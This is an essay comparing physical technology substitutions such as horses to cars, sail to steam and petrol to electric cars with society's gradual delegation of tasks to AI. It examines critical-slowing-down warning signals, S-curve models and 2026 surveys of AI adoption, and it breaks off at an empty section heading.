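# Differences between physical technology substitutions and society's delegation to AI

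## What is being compared, and when a difference matters

Technology substitution is the replacement of one way of meeting a need with another. A family that swaps its petrol car for an electric one is a small part of this change: it still needs to get to work and fetch the shopping, but now does so with a different machine. Researchers usually track substitution by market share, such as the percentage of new cars that run on batteries.

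Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision previously left to a person or an institution. A task here is one distinct piece of work within a job. Suppose a clerk at a building firm checks suppliers' invoices against delivery notes. The firm gives the checking to an AI system, and the clerk looks only at the invoices the system flags. Some months later, the firm lets the system approve payments below a certain sum without asking anyone. Both steps are delegation, though only the second hands over a decision. The clerk still has a job, and the firm has not scrapped any machines.

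In both physical technology substitution and society's delegation to AI, something new takes over from something old, and at some point going back becomes awkward. Substitution has the longer record, and researchers have searched parts of it, including the switch from petrol to electric cars, for statistical signs that a system is nearing a tipping point, a level beyond which a change continues by its own feedbacks. Four differences seem to make it harder to apply their findings to AI: it replaces tasks rather than whole artifacts, it spreads as software, it improves while people are adopting it, and it moves the authority to decide. But even a large difference may have no bearing on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

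### Why anyone wants a warning from history

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its own affairs without any machine seizing power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Once AI does the work more cheaply, these systems no longer need people, and people lose much of their leverage.

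Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many such handovers, each small and sensible to whoever makes it. A firm that insists on human judgement falls behind competitors that do not. The loss also spreads from one system to another, since a company that has grown rich on automated labour can spend the money on changing the law. Eventually people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be effectively irreversible, because those who wanted to reverse it would no longer have the means.

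If that is right, a warning is of little use unless it comes while people can still act on it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for, but do not supply, early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops, research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weak, and historical study of similar dynamics in past technological transitions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also reflect on what is happening to them, organise, quarrel and push back, and a trend that provokes enough opposition may branch or reverse. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider corrective measures and argue that some would backfire. For example, if the state supports citizens whom AI has put out of work, they come to depend on the state, which no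 longer depends on their taxes. Still, the objection has force, because an argument that correction might fail is not evidence that it will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that delegation alone does not establish a permanent endpoint. Human influence shrinks if dependence grows and the practical options for contesting or replacing AI systems disappear.

So the two sides disagree about how strongly a society tends to return to its previous state after a disturbance, and whether that tendency is weakening. There is a body of theory on how to measure both.

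### Critical slowing down

Some tipping points are preceded by warning signs. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, explain why by comparing a system to a ball in a bowl. When pushed, the ball rolls back to the bottom, quickly in a steep bowl and slowly in a shallow one. As a system nears such a tipping point, the feedbacks that restore its usual state weaken, as if the bowl were flattening, and the system takes longer to recover from the same small disturbance. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

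The mathematics is short. Let *y* be the distance between some quantity and its usual level. The quantity could be petrol's share of car sales, or the share of invoices that clerks still check by hand. Then

dy/dt = −λy + noise

Here λ is the recovery rate, and the noise, of strength σ, stands for all the small shocks of ordinary life. Three results follow. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) derives them, but it writes λ as a negative number, so its signs are reversed.

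Without noise, a disturbance shrinks exponentially at rate λ. The recovery time is 1/λ, after which about 37% of the disturbance remains. If λ is 0.10 per day, a disturbance of 10 percentage points falls to 3.7 points after 10 days. If λ is 0.02 per day, it is still 8.2 points after 10 days and takes 50 days to fall to 3.7.

Variance is the usual measure of how widely a quantity fluctuates. Each day, noise adds σ² to the variance and recovery removes 2λ times its current value. The two balance when the variance equals σ²/(2λ). Variance is higher when recovery is slow because old shocks haven't faded by the time new ones arrive.

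Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how closely each observation in a series resembles the one before it. If observations are Δt apart, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any deviation remains at the next observation. This fraction is the autocorrelation, and it approaches 1 as λ approaches zero.

Rising autocorrelation, variance and recovery time are the standard early-warning statistics. In a made-up example, λ falls from 0.10 to 0.02 per day, and σ² is 1 to keep the variances round.

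| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate λ | 0.10 per day | 0.02 per day |
| Recovery time 1/λ | 10 days | 50 days |
| Variance σ²/(2λ) | 5 | 25 |
| Autocorrelation, daily data | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Autocorrelation, fortnightly data | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Autocorrelation, quarterly data (90 days) | about 0 | 0.17 |

The system slows down by the same amount in every row, but how easily an observer can detect this depends heavily on how often they take readings. A year of daily readings fixes the autocorrelation to within about 0.02, so even the small rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is detectable, and in fortnightly data the rise is hard to miss. Quarterly data are nearly useless for this purpose. Ten years of them give only forty observations, which leaves a sampling error of about 0.16 in the estimated autocorrelation, so a rise to 0.17 could easily be due to chance.

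The variance still rises fivefold in quarterly readings, but weaker recovery is not the only possible cause. Dakos and colleagues point out that variance also changes with the way outside forces act on the system, which is why researchers like to see autocorrelation rise alongside it. In the example, shocks 2.2 times as large would multiply the variance by five with no weakening of recovery. An observer with quarterly figures therefore has to rely on variance, the more ambiguous indicator, without the rise in autocorrelation that could have settled the question.

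A fivefold fall in λ would give little notice of a fold, the usual model of an abrupt tipping point. In a fold, the bottom of the bowl and its rim move toward each other until they merge and nothing holds the ball. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that near a fold the recovery rate λ varies with the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. When λ has dropped by half, three quarters of the distance is gone. When it has dropped to a fifth, as in the example, 96% is gone. If the forcing (the outside pressure, such as falling cost or rising capability) changes steadily and needs ten years to cover the whole distance, an observer who sees λ reach 0.02 has about five months left.

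By then the method is less reliable, because it assumes that the forcing changes slowly compared with recovery, so that the system has time to settle around each new usual level. A recovery time of fifty days is already a third of those five months.

Early-warning statistics can also miss a threshold or signal one that is not there. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider an observer who measures the weakening quantity mixed with something stable and unrelated. Adding a steady variance of 20 to the example turns the fivefold rise into a rise of 80%, from 25 to 45, although the system is just as close to its threshold. They conclude that the absence of a signal is no evidence of safety. Dakos and colleagues note that the same statistics rise before smooth changes as well as abrupt ones. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) demonstrates rising variance and slower recovery even in systems with no tipping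 point ahead, where the variables interact to amplify a shock for a while before it fades.

The practical record is mixed too. Dakos and colleagues reviewed twenty years of work and found that most early warnings did well in the majority of case studies. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, describe a whole-lake experiment in which researchers altered the food web and saw the statistics change more than a year before the lake finished changing state. In five natural lakes with well-documented shifts, different indicators often detected something but agreed poorly with one another. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that the method gave no usable warning of honey bee colony collapse. The method seems to work best where researchers already know that a threshold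 exists and roughly what to measure.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) nevertheless proposes using it on AI, by watching measures of skill among people who depend on AI for signs of slowing recovery. In the paper's model, practice builds skill, delegation erodes it, and people delegate more when AI outperforms them. If a fully skilled society that has delegated nothing begins to delegate a little, delegation falls back towards zero at a rate proportional to 1 − *K*, where *K* is the capability of AI as a fraction of an expert's. This recovery rate approaches zero as *K* approaches 1.

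The suggestion is reasonable, but Park and colleagues' own simulations give reason for caution. Average skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 but only 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. The collapse comes well before *K* reaches 1 because random fluctuations push people past the threshold early, so an observer who waited for the recovery rate to get close to zero would wait too long. Park and colleagues also say that present evidence supports the rates at which skills decay but does not yet support the existence of the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

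### When a difference defeats an inference

Applying conclusions about cars or lakes to AI requires an argument by analogy, which uses known similarities between two cases to infer a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes between using an analogy as a source of ideas worth trying and using it as a reason to believe a conclusion. Almost any comparison will do for the first use, but the second requires a stronger one.

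The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished the resemblances between two cases from the causal connections within each. A long list of resemblances is little help if none of them is relevant to the feature one wants to infer. Paul Bartha made this idea into a usable requirement. The familiar case must have a prior association, meaning a definite connection between the features the two cases share and the conclusion, and there must be reason to think that this connection could generalise to the new case.

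A difference between two cases defeats an inference from one to the other only if it affects something the conclusion depends on. For example, cars are made of steel and invoice-checking is not, but this difference doesn't matter for critical slowing down because no step in its derivation depends on steel.

A comparison between two cases can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* is a good example, even though its picture of AI has aged. Advocates of a crash programme for AI liked to cite the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Martin and Halina attribute that project's success to conditions that they argue AI research lacked: the physics was largely settled before it began, the problem was narrow, the world's experts had gathered in one country, and a state at war paid two billion dollars out of fear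 of a German bomb. Because the project's success depended on these conditions, it does not follow that spending as much on AI would also succeed. Yet Martin and Halina keep one lesson from the same comparison. The scientists who built the bomb had little say in how governments used it, and Martin and Halina expect the same of AI researchers. That lesson does not depend on whether the physics was settled.

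The test also applies to reassuring analogies. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, observes that past upheavals, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, eventually became governable through new norms and institutions, and expects much the same of AI, though with a risk of extreme outcomes. Presumably the earlier upheavals became governable because people saw the harm and still had the power to change the rules. If so, the inference carries over to AI only to the extent that delegation leaves people that power, which is the point in dispute.

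A relevant difference removes a reason for believing the conclusion without giving a reason to believe the opposite. If warning signs from car sales turn out not to carry over to AI, that would not show that delegation will come without warning.

Someone might hope to apply three conclusions about substitution to delegation: how fast the change happens, whether warning signs precede it, and whether people can reverse it. Krueger and colleagues use physics to show that these properties don't always occur together, though writers on tipping points often treat them as a package. Ice melts abruptly at its melting point, and cooling the water brings the ice back. Iron becomes magnetic without any jump as it cools through its critical temperature, although its fluctuations grow strikingly beforehand. A bundle of equally strong fibres may snap all at once under increasing load with no preceding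 damage, whereas fibres of moderately varied strength break in larger and larger cascades before the bundle gives way. Large rainforests can be hard to bring back on any human timescale, because specially adapted trees take centuries or more to return. This is an example of hysteresis, in which undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. Krueger and colleagues add that similar mathematics appears in very different systems, but that a result from one does not transfer to another until somebody has checked the assumptions.

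Given the assumptions in the example above, a difference between cars and AI matters for warning signs if it alters the path of λ, the size of the shocks, the interval between observations, or the match between what people measure and what is weakening. It also matters if it makes the forcing too fast for the system to settle. The equation describes only small departures from a usual state and contains no second state for the system to move to, so it cannot support the other two conclusions, about how quickly a society would move once it had tipped and whether it could come back.

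## How physical substitutions proceed, and what warning signs were found in one

The equation for critical slowing down describes a system that stays close to its usual state. To follow a whole replacement, from the first buyers to the last holdouts, forecasters often use a model that Fisher and Pry published in 1971. In *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, Dattée, FitzPatrick and Weil (2007) list the model's assumptions before criticising them. The model assumes that a new technology is often just another way of meeting an old need, that it often replaces the old way completely, and that its percentage growth rate is proportional to the share the old way still holds.

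### The S-curve

Let *f* be the new technology's share, from 0 to 1, so that the old one has 1 − *f*. The model is

df/dt = bf(1 − f)

where *b* is a constant that sets the pace. When *f* is small, almost the whole market is still there to win, and the share grows exponentially at rate *b*. As the old technology runs out, growth slows. The result is an S-shaped curve, steepest at the halfway point.

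Dividing both sides by *f*(1 − *f*) and integrating gives a form that is easier to compare with data:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = bt + constant

The ratio of new to old is *f*/(1 − *f*). Its logarithm rises in a straight line with slope *b*, so two good observations are enough to draw the line and predict the rest of the substitution.

The usual illustration is the replacement of horses by cars in the United States. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) compares the number of registered cars with the number of horses and mules kept off farms. It puts the cars' share at 1% shortly after 1900 and at 50% in 1917. Its vehicle counts suggest that the earlier date was about 1903, since Americans had 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and just under 80,000 in 1905, alongside some 3.3 million non-farm horses and mules. As the share rose from 1% to 50%, the logarithm of the ratio rose from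 −4.6 to zero. This took about fourteen years, so *b* is about 0.33 per year.

If the logarithm keeps rising by 0.33 per year for thirteen more years, it reaches 4.3 in 1930, which corresponds to a predicted share of 98.6% for cars. The actual share in 1930 was 98.7%, with 23 million cars and 0.3 million horses and mules.

The data are too rough to expect such a close match. If cars had reached 1% in 1901, the prediction would be 97.7%. Nakicenovic warns that the horse counts are rough and unevenly spaced, and that the number of horses doesn't equal the number of vehicles, since some wagons needed several horses and some horses carried only a rider. This last problem is less serious than it may seem. If every wagon had needed two horses, the ratio of cars to wagons would be twice the ratio of cars to horses in every year, which would move the whole line about two years earlier without changing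 its slope.

In *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, Mercure (2013) cites an objection from the historian of technology Frank Geels that comparing cars with horses leaves out electric trams and bicycles, which also competed with the horse and influenced the development of the car. Mercure adds that working with shares makes it easy to overlook competitors that never became large.

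### Births and deaths of machines

Fisher and Pry use a value for *b* in their model but do not explain where it comes from. Mercure explains it by treating machines as a population. Machines die when they crash, break down or become too expensive to repair, and the risk depends on their age. The number in use today is therefore the sum of each past year's sales multiplied by the fraction that has survived. Machines are born in factories, and firms pay for factories out of earlier sales, so a technology that has sold little cannot suddenly supply a whole market. Buyers reinforce this limit because they tend to choose what they have seen people like themselves choose.

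A rough argument recovers the S-curve. Each year some fraction of the old machines wears out, which creates openings in proportion to the old technology's share, 1 − *f*. The new technology's capacity to fill those openings, and its visibility to buyers, grow in proportion to its own share, *f*. The rate of substitution is therefore proportional to *f*(1 − *f*), with a constant that depends on how long machines last and how quickly firms can expand production. When buyers clearly prefer the new machine, these physical limits determine how fast it replaces the old one.

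Nakicenovic's figures fit this account. Cars made up half of the road vehicles produced in 1914 and half of those in use three years later. Manufacturers had practically stopped making horse-drawn vehicles by 1924, but horses did not disappear from the roads until 1930. He suggests that this six-year lag reflects the average age of a vehicle at the time.

Mercure points out that fitting an S-curve reliably takes data from beyond the halfway point, by which time most people no longer need the forecast. If lifetimes and factory investment determine *b*, as in the theory, a forecaster can estimate it much earlier.

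### Stalls and sudden drops

Other substitutions have been less orderly. Nakicenovic presents the American merchant fleet's change from sail to steam as a regular process that took about a century. Steamships had 1% of the tonnage in 1819 and more than 90% by the 1920s. Dattée and colleagues also examined the American record and found a thirty-year delay in the middle. Shipbuilders had responded to steam by building much faster sailing ships, the clippers, which appeared in 1845. The shift to steam resumed only in 1875, after engines and steelmaking had improved. A straight line through Nakicenovic's dates puts the halfway point in the late 1880s, which is about right. So a curve can fit the beginning and end of a substitution well and still not show a long delay in between.

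Computer memory chips show the opposite departure. Dattée and colleagues studied ten changes of generation between 1974 and 2004. In nine of them, sales of the older chip dropped suddenly in the same period that the newer one began to offer more memory per dollar. In the tenth, the drop came about a year later. They explain the pattern by the time people take to decide on a purchase. Once the newer chip is better value, nobody new starts considering the older one, but those who were already considering it go on to buy it. Sales hold up until these buyers run out, and then collapse. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier sales would not have predicted the collapse. Dattée's later paper, *Convex drops in technological substitutions* (2017), reports similar drops in many other cases.

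Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating total stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. The chip figures measure sales, while Nakicenovic's figures for horses and cars measure a stock, which shrinks slowly even when sales stop because people keep using what they have. Tankwa regards S-curves as regularities in the data, not as causes or laws.

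These regularities are still fairly strong. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that their growth curves have very similar shapes. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. That is impressive, but a factor of two is a wide margin for someone who needs to know whether a share will be 30% or 60%. Because the database covers only mature technologies, it also leaves out those that began to spread and then failed.

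### Why an S-curve does not prove a tipping point

Even a perfect S-curve would not show that the system had a tipping point. In Fisher and Pry's equation, when *b* is positive, any share above zero grows, whether it starts at 10% or 0.1%, so there is no threshold that a share must cross to succeed. A small share never falls back, so there is no recovery rate to measure. The halfway point is only where growth is fastest.

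A small change to the equation creates a threshold:

df/dt = bf(1 − f)(f − c)

Here *c* is a critical mass. If *c* is 10%, a technology with 9% of the market dwindles to nothing, while one with 11% takes over. When the share is near zero, it falls back at a rate λ = *bc*. If falling battery prices reduce the critical mass that electric cars need, λ falls too, and the market takes longer to return to petrol after each burst of interest. This slower return can be a warning sign. But once the share has passed *c*, it also rises along an S-shaped path, so an observer who sees only the rise will struggle to tell which equation produced it.

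Writers on the subject do not always distinguish S-curves from tipping points. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on sustainable development, places the tipping point where slow growth becomes rapid, so by its definition every S-curve has one. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point in the UK's second-hand electric vehicle market*, define it more strictly as a critical mass, the point at which one more adopter sets off adoption by most of the rest. They added this definition after a referee, Lennart Baumgärtner, asked in the published review what a tipping point could mean for a technology that grows exponentially for decades.

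Boulton and colleagues cite Norway, where electric cars have already taken over, as independent evidence that the car market can tip. Norway's experience shows that a rapid switch is possible but, for the reason just given, not that the switch passed through a threshold. Boulton and colleagues looked for separate evidence of a threshold in how shoppers' interest rose and fell.

### Five bursts of interest in electric cars

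Auto Trader is Britain's largest website for buying and selling cars. Boulton and colleagues obtained daily view counts for each advert from the start of 2018 to July 2023, and calculated what share of the views went to fully electric cars. Only about 6% of the adverts were for new cars, so the results mainly concern second-hand ones. The share was small but growing. Auto Trader's own figures show that electric cars received 0.9% of enquiries, a stronger sign of interest than views, in 2019, 3.5% in 2022 and 7% in 2023.

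The share of views jumped five times to at least three standard deviations above its trend. The British government caused the first two jumps by announcing in February 2020 that it would ban the sale of new petrol cars by 2035, and in November 2020 that it would bring the ban forward to 2030. The third came in September 2021, when a shortage of lorry drivers led to panic buying of fuel. The last two came when fuel prices rose sharply in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and again in June.

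Each time, interest in electric cars rose sharply and then fell back. Boulton and colleagues counted how many days the share took to fall three-quarters of the way back to its level before the shock. After the second shock, this return time increased with each one, and it was more than six times as long for the fifth as for the second. Boulton told Air Quality News that early bursts of interest faded in a few days, while later ones lasted up to several weeks. He and his colleagues interpret this as a loss of resilience in a market dominated by petrol and diesel cars. Because they welcome the change, they call the signs "early opportunity signals" rather than warnings.

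If interest faded exponentially, it would take 1.39/λ to fall three-quarters of the way back, and a sixfold increase in that time would mean that the recovery rate λ had dropped to a sixth. In the earlier made-up example, this time would rise from 14 days to 69. But Boulton and colleagues counted days instead of estimating λ because they found that an exponential curve fitted poorly, especially for the first bursts, which collapsed too quickly.

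Five events are too few for a test of statistical significance, as the paper acknowledges. A second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch to electric cars from so few episodes.

The shocks also differed in how long they lasted. A government announcement is over in a day, while high fuel prices can last for weeks and keep prompting people to look at electric cars. Recovery time measures how strongly the system tends to return to normal only if the cause of the disturbance has stopped. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own starting point allows for differences between events. This corrects for the size of the disturbance, but not for how long its cause lasted. Since the announcements came before the fuel crises, some of the increase in recovery time may reflect longer-lasting causes.

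### Autocorrelation and variance in the daily data

The second half of the analysis uses the whole series, not just the five events. Boulton and colleagues subtracted a smoothed trend, then calculated lag-1 autocorrelation and variance in a two-year window that they moved forward one day at a time. This produced 1,286 values of each statistic. They summarised the trend in each with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a series always rises, −1 if it always falls and 0 if it has no overall direction.

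| | Trend (τ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.758 | 0.016 |
| Variance | 0.885 | below 0.001 |

Both trends are strong. To calculate the p-values, Boulton and colleagues shuffled the detrended data 10,000 times and counted how often a shuffled series produced a stronger trend than the original data.

The 1,286 values contain much less information than their number suggests. Fewer than three separate two-year windows fit into five and a half years, so the windows overlap heavily. Neighbouring values come from almost identical data, and one burst of interest affects every window that includes it. Baumgärtner raised this problem in his review. He also doubted the shuffling test because it destroys the series' autocorrelation, or memory. Boulton and colleagues replied that this was the purpose, since they wanted to know what trends could arise by chance. Their reply only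 partly answers the objection. The shuffled series do have the same overlapping windows as the real one, but they have no memory. To test whether memory increased, the fair comparison is with series whose memory stays constant.

The dates of the shocks add to the problem. A two-year window ending in January 2020 contains none of the five, while one ending in late June 2022 contains four, and bigger shocks raise the variance by themselves. The method assumes white noise, a steady stream of independent random shocks, and Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in their data does not fit this assumption. They also report that the events generally made the autocorrelation jump. However, the variance and autocorrelation both still rise significantly when they smooth the data to filter out the bursts, and the increases hold for a range of window lengths.

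Variance could also have risen because the share grew, since larger shares usually fluctuate by more percentage points. If a share typically varies by a tenth of its own value, growth from 1% to 3% multiplies the variance by nine without any loss of resilience. This objection applies less to autocorrelation, so the evidence for a loss of resilience depends mostly on autocorrelation, the weaker of the two results.

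Boulton and colleagues then divided the adverts into £5,000 price bands, because they reasoned that cheaper electric cars would match the price of petrol ones sooner and might tip first. The autocorrelation of the view share tended to rise in bands up to about £70,000, and the variance in bands up to about £60,000. In the £10,000–£15,000 and £15,000–£20,000 bands, the view share turned sharply upwards from December 2022, and Boulton and colleagues suggest that these parts of the market may already have tipped. However, most of the trends in individual bands were not statistically significant, particularly those in autocorrelation. They also studied some bands more closely because those bands looked as if they had tipped, so it is less surprising that they found signs beforehand.

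The upturn in views also has an ordinary explanation. Many drivers had leased new electric cars in 2020, and when the three-year leases ended, the cars reached the second-hand market and prices fell. Boulton and colleagues think this plausibly drove the increase, but they date the extra supply from March 2023, so it cannot explain the first three months of the upturn.

Boulton and colleagues measured attention to car adverts. A person can look at twenty adverts in an evening without buying a car, and doesn't have to wait for an old car to wear out before looking at a new one. Replacing the cars on the road is slower. Between 2022 and 2023 the number of electric cars on British roads rose from 950,000 to 1.58 million, but that was still only 5% of the fleet. Boulton and colleagues expect a tipping point in sales to follow the one in interest, but the advert data alone cannot show whether it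 will.

### The companion study of car sales

Boulton and colleagues referred to a then unpublished study that had found similar signs in sales. Mercure, Lam and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in December 2025 as *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*. It examined petrol and diesel cars' share of sales in China, in the United States, and in Germany, Britain and France combined. The study extends Boulton and colleagues' work to new data, but it is not an independent check because Boulton, Buxton and Lenton are among its authors.

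Mercure and colleagues ended each series at the start of 2020, just before the petrol share began to drop sharply in Europe and China, which also kept the pandemic out of the data. They removed the trend, then calculated autocorrelation and variance in a sixty-six-month window, half the length of the series, moving it forward one month at a time. Both statistics rose strongly in Europe and China. In the United States they showed no consistent pattern, and no abrupt drop in the petrol share followed.

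The American result makes the study more persuasive, since a method that found warning signs everywhere would be useless. But the study covers only three markets, and only two windows of that length fit into each series without overlapping. The researchers also knew when the drop had happened and where to cut the data, which someone watching in 2018 would not have known. The objection about variance applies here too, because petrol's share could hardly fluctuate while almost no electric cars were being sold.

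Mercure and colleagues combine these statistics with other evidence, using four criteria: rapid growth of electric cars alongside a rapid decline of petrol ones, rising autocorrelation, falling costs that bring electric cars close to the price of petrol ones, and a shift in the range of models that manufacturers offer. Europe and China meet all four, while the United States meets all but rising autocorrelation. In their simulations, electric cars dominate the fleets of Europe and China by 2050 under existing policies, but not those of the United States or India. They conclude that the tipping point in the leading markets has arrived or will arrive within the next few years.

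The University of Exeter's announcement, *'Tipping point' to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*, goes further and describes a threshold that has "triggered an irreversible shift". The article itself says only that electric cars *could* irreversibly replace petrol ones, and that the pace depends on policy, including new tariffs. Its argument for irreversibility is reasonable, but it is based on the cost of converting factories, not on autocorrelation. Converting a production line is expensive, and manufacturers expect to earn the money back over at least a decade, so returning to petrol would be costly once they had made the change.

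### What the evidence depends on

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) observe in *Early warning signals* that the best-known successes of such signals share a rapid shift, slowing recovery beforehand and an underlying mechanism that explains both. Outside these cases, an abrupt shift and slowing recovery can each occur without the other. According to *Global Tipping Points* (2023), attempts to detect such signals before economic shocks have had mixed success. The evidence from cars therefore depends on several conditions.

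One requirement for tracking a substitution by share is a fixed unit. An advert view or a car sale was the same unit in 2018 as in 2023. If the unit changes, the share can rise or fall even though people's behaviour stays the same.

The measure must also keep the same relation to whatever is weakening. If Auto Trader had started placing electric cars at the top of its search results in 2021, views of them would have increased and bursts of interest might have lasted longer, without shoppers becoming any more willing to give up petrol.

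The system must also have a restoring force that pulls it back after a disturbance. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* (2025) identifies two such forces in the British car market: lobbying by businesses that would lose from the change, and misinformation campaigns against electric cars. For views of adverts, the force may simply be habit, as people go back to browsing petrol cars once filling stations have fuel again. Boulton and colleagues infer from the slower returns that the force is weakening, but they do not observe the force itself.

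Warning signs appear only if the pressure on a system changes slowly compared with how fast the system recovers from disturbances. Boulton and colleagues think this held for cars, because governments tightened emission rules gradually and set different dates for ending petrol car sales. They add that a sudden worldwide ban could tip the market too fast for any signal to appear beforehand.

Finally, the data must be frequent enough to measure the recovery. If the early bursts of interest faded exponentially by three-quarters in four days, and the late ones took twenty-four days to fade as much, autocorrelation would rise from 0.71 to 0.94 in daily data. In monthly data it would rise only from zero to 0.18, which could easily be chance in sixty-six observations. So if the slowing that Mercure and colleagues found in monthly sales is real, it probably reflects something that recovers more slowly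 than shoppers' attention, perhaps the plans of buyers and manufacturers.

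## Replacing tasks within jobs instead of whole artifacts

Delegation to AI is harder to measure than the switch from petrol to electric cars, because people usually hand over part of a job and keep the rest. Hybrids aside, a car buyer chooses one type or the other, so the two market shares add up to 100%.

Economists describe the automation of tasks within jobs with the task model. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either workers or capital, meaning machines and software. A job is a bundle of tasks. Automation takes tasks out of the bundle, which they call the displacement effect. They also describe a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks bring work back to people. They attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement.

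A firm makes the choice separately for each task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the condition for using a machine as

ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w

where ψₖ is what a unit of capital produces at that task, *r* is its price, ψₗ is what an hour of labour produces and *w* is the wage. In other words, the machine gets the task if it produces at least as much per dollar. A clerk who costs $30 an hour and checks twenty invoices in that time costs $1.50 per invoice, so an AI system that does the same checks for $1 takes over. The clerk may still be far cheaper than the system at calming an angry supplier. As AI improves, it passes this test for one task after another, and Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, accordingly describes machines replacing labour in "a widening range of tasks".

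### Why no single share describes the change

Suppose the clerk has ten tasks and AI takes over three of them, or 30%. The firm then gives the clerk two new tasks, investigating invoices the system flags and keeping supplier records tidy enough for the system to use. AI's share falls to 25%, although it still does the same three tasks. Fisher and Pry's equation cannot represent this change, because in it the old and new technologies divide a fixed whole.

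Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by defining tasks so broadly that the list never changes. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. With a fixed list, it is possible in principle to calculate the share of tasks that machines do, but somebody still has to decide which tasks machines have taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, and call this step a "heroic measurement".

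Even a well-defined share of tasks might not follow an S-curve. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which data from automated tasks help to automate others. If automation eventually becomes complete in this model, people's share of tasks shrinks as a power law, which has a much longer tail than an S-curve. Suppose people do 10% of tasks in year 10 and 5% in year 20. If their share is inversely proportional to time, they still do 1% in year 100. An S-curve through the same two points would leave them about 0.01%.

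### What the 2026 surveys measured

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a government database, and picked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work then said which of these tasks it regularly helped them with.

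Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. The share of workers using AI also exceeds 20% for two in five tasks, but it exceeds 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest share, 61%, is for reading documents to gather technical information. Only 8% use AI to check documents for accuracy or compliance, which is close to what the clerk does with invoices, although a prediction based on AI's technical potential was 28%. Bick and colleagues suspect that regulation, privacy and liability limit the use of AI for some of this work.

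These figures measure use, which is broader than delegation. A worker who asks a chatbot to polish one sentence of a report can give the same survey answer as one who has it write the whole report. The survey also doesn't count AI built into other software if workers don't notice it.

Records of chatbot conversations give a different picture from surveys. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and found that no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats fall under editing documents, yet the occupations that officially include this task employ only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks for help with the wording of a contract would say she is drafting a contract, but a classifier that sees only the chat may well file it under editing. Researchers do not yet have a stable way to count tasks, let alone to measure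 what share of them AI does.

The US Census Bureau asked firms about their use of AI in a supplement to its regular business survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Of these firms, 57% used it in three or fewer of the fifteen functions listed. Workers used AI in their own tasks at 23% of firms. This share is higher than the 18% because some workers use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, though there are also firms that have adopted AI where workers don't use it in their tasks.

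The two kinds of use also seem to affect employment differently. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more functions, but they were not significantly linked to workers' use of AI in tasks once the analysis controlled for business functions and investment.

Other surveys give very different figures for AI adoption, and much of the difference comes from what they count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three figures from late 2025: 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce was employed by firms that had adopted AI. Firms with fewer than fifty employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of jobs, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. Large firms are also the heaviest users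 of AI. Someone fitting an S-curve would therefore conclude that the halfway point of adoption was years away if they used the 18% figure, but that it had already passed if they used the 78% figure.

### A changed question

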